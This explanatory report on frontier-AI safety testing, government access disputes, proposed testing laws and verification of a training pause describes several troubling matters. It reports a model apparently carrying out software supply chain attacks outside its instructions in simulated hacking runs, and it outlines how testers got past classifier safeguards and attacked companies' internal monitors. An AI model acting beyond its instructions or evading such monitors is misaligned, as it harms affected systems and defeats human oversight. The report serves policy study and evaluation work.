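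**Biological danger** is only partly testable. Testers can measure a model's knowledge, and AISI's uplift study measured whether people could write laboratory instructions. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to follow such instructions and make a dangerous virus. Evaluators reply that they can use harmless substitutes and treat strong knowledge as a warning without waiting for proof. This will sometimes restrict a model that would not have helped anyone do harm. Evaluators can also test safeguards. In October 2026 AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but might not survive further training by users.

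**Slow social harm**, such as damage to elections, employment or people's trust in one another, is the hardest to find before release because it depends on what millions of people do with a model over months or years, which no laboratory can reproduce. But evaluators can do more than test models. AISI has analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use, run large experiments on persuasion and studied how people use chatbots for political information. This work can reveal a harm early in its spread, but it is closer to public health monitoring than to pre-deployment testing. A pause on new models would not do much about slow social harm either.

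**Loss of control** depends on whether a model could escape human control and whether it would try. Ability is reasonably testable, as AISI's self-copying tests show. Inclination is much harder to test, as the results for GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI found that in realistic browsing and workplace settings the model was significantly less likely than its predecessor to take harmful actions that nobody had asked for. AISI found the reverse in simulated hacking tasks with OpenAI's cyber filters off, where GPT-6 Astra carried out software supply chain attacks outside its instructions more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be true because the settings were so different, so there is no single answer to whether the newer model is better behaved.

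The evaluators' best reply is the control evaluation, in which testers assume that a model may be hostile and check whether a company's monitoring would catch it. AISI has a team that attacks frontier companies' internal monitors for this purpose. These tests don't require knowing what a model would do when unobserved, so evaluation awareness undermines them less. But testers can try only the attacks that they and their available models can devise. A pass is therefore good evidence about systems roughly as capable as those models, but much weaker evidence about the far more capable systems that pause advocates fear.

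## Do test results change what developers and governments do?

Developers have repaired safeguards because government testers broke them. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with AISI and its American counterpart, then called CAISI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the two institutes attacked several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests to Anthropic's Claude models. The testers got through by disguising their requests, slipping in misleading instructions and automating their attacks. In response, Anthropic changed the system's design and improved particular filters. CAISI also found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day.

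Ordinary customers could not have done all of this work. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the companies with giving the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Both sides have reasons to present the partnership as a success, but they name the systems and describe what changed, which is better evidence than a general claim that testing helps.

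None of these accounts names a release that a developer cancelled or postponed because of a state evaluation. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested, and companies released the models anyway. That may be reasonable if they closed the routes AISI found and judged the remaining risk acceptable. AISI doesn't pass or fail models, and it wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

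In other cases, it is unclear whether a finding changed anything. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but published its finding about unsanctioned supply chain attacks on 28 September 2026, when customers already had the model. Public sources don't establish whether OpenAI changed the model in response.

Grok, the chatbot that produced millions of sexualised images, is even harder to judge. When an MP asked whether AISI had assessed it before launch, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say, citing commercial and security reasons (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026). So outsiders can't tell whether AISI never tested Grok, tested it and missed the problem, or warned the developer without result. Better access would solve the first problem and better tests the second, but only a power to compel changes would solve the third.

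### Who counted the vulnerabilities

The British government has published several totals for the weaknesses AISI has found. AISI or a minister supplied all of them.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| "Dozens of vulnerabilities" | AISI's director, December 2025 | Weaknesses found in biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 62,000 vulnerabilities | AISI's director, December 2025 | Results of a mass attack on AI agents, run with the company Gray Swan |
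| "A large number" | The AI minister, March 2026 | Weaknesses that developers addressed before release |
| "Tens of thousands" | The AI minister, June 2026 | Apparently the same mass attack |

The two figures from December come from *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Raconteur describes the 62,000 as the number of harmful behaviours that 1.8 million attempts drew out of 22 anonymised models. On that description, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, and the figure is not a count of separate flaws, since thousands of the successful attempts may have exploited the same weakness. Because the models are anonymous, nobody outside the exercise can check whether their developers fixed anything.

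Only the minister's "large number" refers to repairs, and he gave no figure. A month later, according to Parallel Parliament, he told Parliament that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" before models are deployed, but he gave no examples.

The government has reported more clearly on its own software. In a series of hackathons, officials used AI models to search departments' code for weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports that they found 407, and that departments have fixed every critical or high-risk weakness they judged exploitable. AISI could publish a similar record without naming models, giving the number of serious flaws it found, how many the developers fixed before release and how long the repairs took. Without such a record, supporters of testing can show that findings sometimes lead to fixes, but not how often.

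### The 40-fold rise in effort

The 40-fold rise in the effort needed to jailbreak a model comes from a comparison of two leading systems released six months apart. The AI Security Institute timed an expert searching for a universal jailbreak for each. The expert took 10 minutes with the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours with the later one, which required a new method. Both attacks worked about equally well.

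The comparison covers only two systems and one kind of danger, biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than most. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) presented the figure as a change over two years, which makes it look like a general trend. AISI found uneven progress. Basic, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some very recent models, and the same model could be much easier to break on requests unrelated to biology.

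AISI attributes the rise to safeguards that companies added, including safety training, filters that monitor conversations in real time and faster fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks. It doesn't claim that its testing caused the rise. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much a developer spends on it.

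Testing probably contributed something, since AISI and CAISI helped Anthropic improve the kind of filter that AISI credits. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's own work multiplied the effort an attacker needed by 20 and the government testers' findings doubled it again. The total increase would be 40-fold, but it would still have been 20-fold without the testers. Testing may also help indirectly if developers build stronger safeguards because they expect AISI to attack them. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle how much testing contributed, such as the time needed to break the same model before and after its developer acted on AISI's report.

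Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of safeguard strength. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that takes a human expert seven hours to break gives less protection if software can break it instead.

### When governments did act

Governments have used test results most readily to warn people. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, two British ministers published an *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which told companies to strengthen their defences. According to Quinn, the ministers relied on AISI testing which indicated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every four months. A warning like this can reduce harm even if the developer changes nothing, provided businesses follow the advice.

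The US government took the strongest action, in response to a finding that did not come from an evaluation body. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models down for everyone, days after launching them. The company said the government became concerned because researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The administration lifted the restrictions weeks later but allowed only approved American organisations to use Mythos 5. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

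AISI had access to Fable before its release and may have found the same weakness or a different one, but the public record doesn't show that its work influenced the American decision. The episode shows that a government can take a model off the market within days, without a treaty or a new law, if it is alarmed enough. But the order only covered who could use the models, so Anthropic was still free to train their successors.

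In the earlier example, testing was better than stopping immediately only if at least 53% of dangerous models were halted or repaired in a way that removed the danger. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) claims that AISI's findings help companies make "risk‑aware deployment decisions", but nobody publishes the number of dangerous findings or what happened after each one, so we can't check whether testing meets that threshold. The record of repairs gives some reason for optimism about misuse. For loss of control, developers may not know how to make a repair, and there is no record of a state evaluation causing a halt.

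### The dispute over access

Evaluation bodies can't influence models they never see, and both AISI and its American counterpart rely on voluntary agreements for early access to models. The first American agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The arrangement worked with little public trouble until September 2026.

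At the start of that month, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. It explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had not been given the model, but pointed out that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

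On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). Officials also wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with allies.

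On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would again be able to test models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

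Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI's access was probably incomplete for longer. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for the same reason, the gap lasted about 40 days.

The dispute was short, but three new models came out during it. AISI could still have tested them afterwards as an ordinary customer, but it would have lost the chance to have flaws fixed before release, and perhaps the special access that lets it test models with their filters off.

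The dispute weakens the argument that voluntary access is good enough because companies want to cooperate. The companies' willingness didn't matter much here, because a government with more influence over them asked them to stop. Britain regained access through diplomacy. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

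A British law requiring access would only partly help. Parliament could keep an untested model off the British market, which would give American companies a reason to cooperate. But if the US government ordered them not to share a model, the companies might have to choose which country's law to obey, and the American market is larger. Narayan has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Supporters of the voluntary system can argue that it survived a serious political challenge, and that the White House wanted to see the models first because it thought testing them was valuable.

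### What each law lets a government stop

The US has one voluntary arrangement, and several bills before Congress would go further. The EU already has legal powers over models on its market.

| Measure | Who examines the model | What the government could stop | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | American agencies, for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Nothing | Any developer that declines |
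| American AI Security Act (bill) | The National Security Agency, for 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Release, until the developer follows the agency's recommendations | Training and use inside the company |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Nobody routinely, but companies must report serious incidents within 15 days | The running of a covered system | Unreleased models and incidents during structured tests |
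| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission, when it decides to investigate | Availability in the EU | Development before a model reaches the market |

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to hand over covered models, with information about their training and safety tests, before releasing them or deploying substantially modified versions. The National Security Agency would look for abilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that outside testing groups can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

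Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on AISI's Zero Energy range was about 15 hours. But AISI needed five months to build the range, so the NSA would have to prepare tests before it knew what a new model could do. Reviews would also overlap, since developers released three notable models on one day in September. If the agency was understaffed and missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without a finished review.

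Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, more than 14 times the daily revenue of a system that earns $500 million a year, the bill's threshold.

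The bill might not have covered the hack that prompted it, because the hack began in a structured test with a model OpenAI hadn't released. The revenue threshold is based on what the operator earned from the system in the previous year, so a new model could also fall outside the law during its first months unless regulators counted it as part of an older product. This makes the bill best suited to mature products, although the worry about loss of control is mostly about the newest ones.

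Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can examine a general-purpose model through the developer's normal interface or request deeper access, including to its source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger. If an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also take a model off the EU market. These powers come closest to the duty to act that pause advocates say AISI lacks.

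The Commission's powers have two limits. First, the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission generally couldn't have stopped an internal test like OpenAI's. Second, the Act lets the Commission demand a withdrawal after a bad result but doesn't require it to, and the Commission would have to weigh the danger against the anger of the developer's home government.

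Of the measures in the table, only the EU's are binding law. The American AI Security Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were in committee in late November. Lieu wants his bill passed before the new Congress meets in January, when he will join the leadership of a Democratic House. A new White House task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, according to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*.

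None of the four measures lets a government respond to a bad test result by stopping a company from training a model or using it internally. That would require something closer to the bills to ban superintelligence, or to Amodei's proposal for thresholds that block training.

### What drug approval shows about deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had the power to keep new drugs off the market since 1938. Under a law passed that year, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate and repeatedly judged the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. In countries where doctors prescribed the drug freely, it caused severe birth defects in an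 estimated 10,000 or more children.

Since Congress changed the law in 1962, a drug has needed the FDA's explicit approval, based on well-controlled studies showing that it works. The company has to wait until the agency decides. The American AI Security Act would use the older arrangement for AI, allowing a company to proceed if the government doesn't object.

The stricter law had clear benefits and drawbacks. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 drug products from the years before 1962, it found that roughly 1,000 were not effective for their claimed uses. But the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half after the law changed. The law probably caused only part of the drop, since introductions fell in other countries too. Delays also harmed patients who might have benefited from new drugs, and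 these patients are harder to count than those injured by a bad drug.

Complaints about slow drug reviews led Congress to a compromise in 1992, under which companies pay fees that fund more reviewers and the FDA aims to decide by set deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. It reported that the drugs approved just before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons (confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and about 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning.

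The interval is wide because regulators rarely withdraw drugs, and FDA staff disputed the study's data. Drugs approved just before a deadline may also have been riskier to begin with. A larger 2012 analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among these drugs. Together, the studies suggest that hurried reviewers approve some products they would otherwise have questioned further.

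This lesson applies to a 30-day review of AI models, which is far shorter than a typical drug review. A deadline would do less harm if missing it delayed the release, because the reviewer would no longer have to choose between a hurried decision and none. Developers would object, as drug companies did before 1992, that an agency could then block them by doing nothing. Paying for enough testers would answer part of that objection.

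Other parts of the comparison don't hold. A drug's chemical composition stays the same after approval, while a developer can modify a model or give it new tools. Drug trials also measure an effect directly in people, whereas a test of an AI model shows only the minimum it can do. But since the 1960s, companies have had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a new drug on people, and the agency can stop a trial. AI regulators lack this power and might need it more. An equivalent rule for AI would require companies to get permission before running a powerful new model internally.

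### What the Boeing 737 MAX shows about delegation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that aircraft are safe to fly, but it lets selected employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. This saves money and uses the people who know the aircraft best, but it also helped the Boeing 737 MAX pass with a dangerous design. A single faulty sensor could cause the plane's MCAS software to push its nose down repeatedly, and Boeing made the software more powerful during development without making sure that FAA officials understood the change.

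A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA then estimated that without a repair the fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to a 2020 House committee report. The agency had the legal power to ground the plane but let it fly while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The committee also found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important information, and that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

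For AI, the estimate of 15 crashes is the most troubling part, because the FAA had the authority to act on it and still chose to wait for a fix. Giving AISI the power to halt a model would remove one obstacle, but its officials would face the same pressure to accept a developer's assurance that a fix was coming. That pressure is an argument for an automatic halt that stays in place until someone justifies lifting it.

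Amodei's proposed law would also delegate testing, in this case to licensed private organisations. METR's researchers already work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. These researchers are more independent than the Boeing staff who checked Boeing's own plane, but they still need the company's cooperation. The risk would be smaller if the government chose and paid the testers, and if they could report directly to it without the developer's approval.

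Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX quickly once they decided to. China acted the day after the second crash, other countries followed, and the US grounded the plane two days after China. American airlines could not fly passengers on it again for about 20 months. Countries needed no new treaty because each one controls its own airspace and can see which planes are in it. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers almost as easily, and Anthropic did so in June. But nobody could switch off an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded.

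Congress strengthened the law in both industries after people had died, reforming drug approval after thalidomide and aircraft certification in December 2020, after the two crashes. People who expect AI to cause limited accidents first can reasonably hope that testing laws will improve in the same way. But to prevent an irreversible loss of control, governments would need the powers before the first disaster, and drug and aviation regulation offer little precedent for that.

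## Can a pause on frontier training be verified?

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply. To verify a pause, officials must determine whether anybody is using a large number of chips for training that the agreement forbids. That is a more factual question than whether a model is dangerous, which officials must judge under testing laws.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to track new chips from the factory, find existing chips, and check that known chips do nothing prohibited. The paper compares eight proposals, which overlap heavily. Seven would use on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations, and six satellites. One of the eight, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School, also includes tamper-proof cameras, monitoring devices on and beside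 the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. The overlap shows that researchers broadly agree on a design, but no government has tried it on AI.

### What inspectors would check

Inspectors would start with chip production, because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory. Inspectors could record every chip as it left these few plants and track it to its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any plant whose output inspectors couldn't track. A halt is easy to confirm from satellite images and electricity use.

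Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. Owners would declare the chips they already had and move them into registered data centres, where inspectors would count them and compare the totals with manufacturers' shipping records.

Inside a data centre, inspectors would meter the incoming power cable to see how much electricity the chips use, and tap the network to record the data the chips exchange. If these measurements implied that the chips had done twice as much work as the operator declared, the operator would have to explain the difference.

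To check what kind of work the chips are doing, inspectors could ask the operator to declare each job and then rerun a sample of it on a separate computer that both sides trust. If the results didn't match, the declaration would be false. The chips could also keep secure records of their own activity.

Finally, inspectors would talk to staff. Engineers know what they are training, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services.

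Two 2025 papers assessed how ready these methods were. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by MIRI researchers, rated a method "high" if no technical hurdle remained, "medium" if it needed significant work, and "low" if it lacked even a working prototype. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, drew on 18 expert interviews.

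| What inspectors check | Main method | MIRI's grade | View of Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Factory inspections | Medium | Not one of their six layers |
| Chip location | Shipping records and visits to data centres | High | Satellite images can supplement stronger checks |
| Power and traffic | Monitoring from outside the chips | High | Could work with existing chips, but technical problems remain |
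| Kind of work | Monitoring by the chips themselves | Low | Gives the fullest view, but insecure chips may need replacing |
| Staff | Whistleblowers and intelligence | High | Ready soonest, but effectiveness is unclear |

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on devices attached to them (network taps and physical sensors such as power meters), and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence). Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Today only the layers that rely on people are close to ready, and they expect that a determined state could get around the other three until researchers make substantial progress.

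This doesn't necessarily contradict MIRI's high grade for monitoring data centres, because the grade also covers blunt measures, such as switching chips off and limiting the connections between them. Baker and colleagues wanted to go further and confirm what the chips are doing without exposing a company's models, data or code. A government can therefore verify a complete shutdown much sooner than it can verify that a running data centre is obeying the rules.

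Baker and colleagues also studied an easier target than MIRI's draft treaty would set. Their methods cover the use of thousands of chips for several months, while the treaty would require monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Their cautious optimism therefore doesn't extend to clusters near that threshold.

Some advocates think governments can start verifying a pause without new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. A company would struggle to hide months of forbidden work from inspectors with that much access.

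Inspectors verifying a pause would also see their rivals' trade secrets. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also threaten a country's security. Inspecting declared companies also wouldn't reveal an undeclared project.

Whistleblowers might expose a secret project, but like satellites, they work best against large ones. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that somebody reports it is about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), and with 20 people it is about 18%. The 1% figure is invented, and the real one could be far lower in a country that punishes informers.

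### Telling training from inference

A pause that let people keep using existing models would leave millions of chips running, so inspectors would have to tell inference from training. Power use can help them do this. In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate at high power, then use less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because the mix of requests keeps changing.

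Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside a building's computers could pick up the rhythm of AI training. They simulated data centres dominated by either one large training run or inference, with smaller training jobs in the background. Because real training runs speed up and slow down, they used a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. When the operator wasn't trying to hide anything, the method detected at least 96% of the large training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms for 1% of the data centres dominated by inference.

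Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, checking an honest data centre every five minutes would set off about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine readings over longer periods. When Kimpson and colleagues combined readings over a full day, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their method caught at least 87% of the training runs that used the best disguise they found. If inspectors monitored 1,000 data centres, that rate would produce about one false alarm a day, which they could follow up with a visit.

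The odds of detection would improve over a run that lasted months, although perhaps not by much if a disguise that worked one day also worked the next. In small-scale experiments, an operator who disguised the training needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

The results are encouraging for a cheap device, but all the power readings came from a simulation. The meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other programs with a similar cycle would also set it off. The forbidden run accounted for about 90% of the computing load, so a treaty with a low limit would need a method that also finds runs taking a much smaller share. Sensors closer to the chips can miss training too. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which readings from the chips' own counters identified training 98.2% of the time, but only 43% to 87% of the time in the hardest disguised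 cases.

The accuracy a verification method needs depends on what follows an alarm. Some mistakes are acceptable if an alarm prompts an inspection, but not if it triggers sanctions or the military strikes that MIRI's draft would permit.

### The chips that already exist

Verifying a pause through inspections assumes that inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of them to a company, 1.12 million to China in general, and 3.36 million to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

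Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell an inspector which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the world's chips, although Epoch looked only for big, visible sites and had no legal powers. Inspectors with access to company records would do better.

William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. That is about 0.5% of the world's stock. A register that found 99% of chips would still miss 200,000, enough for about two such runs if one party controlled them all. The missing chips would more likely be scattered among many owners, so the register would still rule out most dangers. But the chip count alone couldn't rule out a hidden national project.

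Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI's 16-chip limit is about 600 times smaller, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable before the other two tasks do. The search would be a one-off if inspectors controlled production from the day the treaty began, because nobody could add new chips to the hidden stock, which would age and break down.

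Fithian is more optimistic, because AI chips are expensive and leave paper trails. A business that buys $10 million of equipment will normally declare it to get the tax relief. This is a good argument about companies in countries that share their records, but it is weaker for a government that wants to hide chips, which controls its own tax office.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". They would stop the production of training-capable chips instead of monitoring those chips indefinitely. Factories would switch to inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are practically useless for training new ones.

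To train a model, a chip has to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors, and then change it, while inference needs neither step. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the authors, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training requires and specialise in the rest. One existing design goes further and builds a particular model's weights into the circuits, so nobody can change them. Governments could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety tests.

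Under the plan, owners would first register their older chips, and inspectors would use methods like those above to check that nobody was training on them. As inference-only chips became plentiful, governments would retire the old ones so that nobody could use them in a new AI race. Some might be kept in "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites that would use them for declared and open research.

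Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, give two main reasons why a pause in AI development could last a decade or more. The first is the supply chain. An ASML chipmaking machine travels in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and depends on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Fithian says China has gone further than any other country toward building its whole supply chain at home, but still isn't close to finishing.

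The second is how large a violation would have to be to matter. Training a model well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A violator would have to assemble them and convince the world throughout that they were being used for something else. Fithian also claims that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. He accepts that the tools for checking existing chips need more work, but thinks inspectors could notice a violation this big without perfect tools.

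An economic argument also supports the plan. Companies rarely buy chips built for one model because better models replace that model within months. If a pause stopped new frontier models from arriving, those chips would become a sensible purchase, which would create demand for the hardware the pause needs.

According to the English version of the article, published by Mint, governments might lose patience, miss too many chips in the census or fail to monitor factories strictly enough, and the companies that own today's best models could become privileged monopolists. The article also assumes that the US and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other has. MIRI's researchers graded inference-only hardware "medium" in 2025, meaning that making the chips would take significant work but no scientific breakthrough. They gave a "low" grade to checking that new chips contain the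 security features a treaty requires, a task similar to checking that a chip can't be used for training.

Once the old chips are gone, the hardwired pause removes much of the need to tell training from inference. It is therefore easier to verify in its fifth year than in its first, whereas a pause that leaves training-capable chips in use gets harder to verify over time. The hardwired pause is hardest to verify during the transition, when all the old chips are still in place and the new ones are only beginning to arrive.

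### Why a run needs fewer chips each year

The strongest objection to a decade-long pause is that training keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 100,000 ÷ 3ᵗ of the same chips after *t* years, running for the same length of time. The table also shows a slower rate, since a pause might discourage efficiency research.

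| Years into the pause | Chips needed if efficiency improves threefold a year | Chips needed if it improves 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,100 | 44,400 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 19,800 |
| 8 | 15 | 3,900 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,700 |

At the threefold rate, the run would be too small for satellites to detect reliably after about two years, and would fall below MIRI's 16-chip limit after about eight. At the slower rate, it would still need 1,700 chips after ten years, which is within the reach of Baker and colleagues' methods. The case for a ten-year pause depends heavily on which rate is closer to the truth, and Eichengreen and colleagues say the pause's length depends on how fast efficiency improves.

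The table may be too pessimistic. It describes a model as capable as Astra, which already exists, while a pause is meant to prevent stronger models. A run that needs ten times as much compute would take about two years longer to become possible on any given number of chips. Developers also need many chips to test whether a new method works at full scale, so cutting off the chips should slow improvements in training methods. Nobody knows by how much, and AI systems that help with research could speed those improvements up.

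A treaty can respond by lowering its limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel should revise the limit regularly, using tests of general ability. If a new model matched an older one with a tenth of the compute, the panel would know that the limit had become too loose. Evaluation bodies could run those tests without having to recognise every dangerous ability. But the panel would learn only about disclosed improvements, and a lower limit would bring smaller sites under inspection, where detection is weakest.

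Restricting research into training methods, as MIRI's draft would, addresses the cause, but it is much harder to verify than a limit on chips because a new training method can start as a few pages of mathematics. MIRI's researchers graded the surveillance of AI research "medium", but success would probably require governments to watch what individual scientists do. A long pause could therefore require a level of intrusion that a two-year pause doesn't.

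### Breakout time

Inspectors only need to detect cheating early enough for others to respond. Breakout time is how long a party that abandons a pause would need to reach a dangerous capability. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited the country's uranium enrichment so that making enough material for a bomb would take longer. Supporters of that deal said it raised the breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The essay attributes the deal's later collapse to politics rather than to a flaw in this part of its design.

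For AI, breakout time depends partly on how many training-capable chips a country has. At full speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁰ operations a second. If a dangerous model took 10²⁷ operations to train, they would need about 116 days. With 10,000 chips, training would take more than three years. Real runs are slower, but retiring nine in ten chips would still make the final run take ten times as long.

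A lower limit on training also lengthens breakout time, because developers usually build up to a much larger run in stages, solving the problems that appear at each new scale. As a hypothetical example, suppose danger begins at 10²⁸ operations and each tenfold increase takes six months. A country that had never gone beyond MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would need four increases, or two years, to reach that point. Under Aguirre's looser example of 10²⁷, it would need one increase, or six months.

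This advantage shrinks once developers have passed the lower limit. A company that has trained a model with 10²⁷ operations keeps that experience after its government signs a treaty. A low limit would have lengthened breakout time far more in 2023 than it would now. Today, cutting the number of training-capable chips would probably lengthen it more than a low limit.

Breakout time also changes during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two powers, examines a follower that starts six months behind the leader. At first, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress had come from the leader's ideas and new ones would stop coming. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that in the real race China is six to seven months behind the US, but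 would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work.

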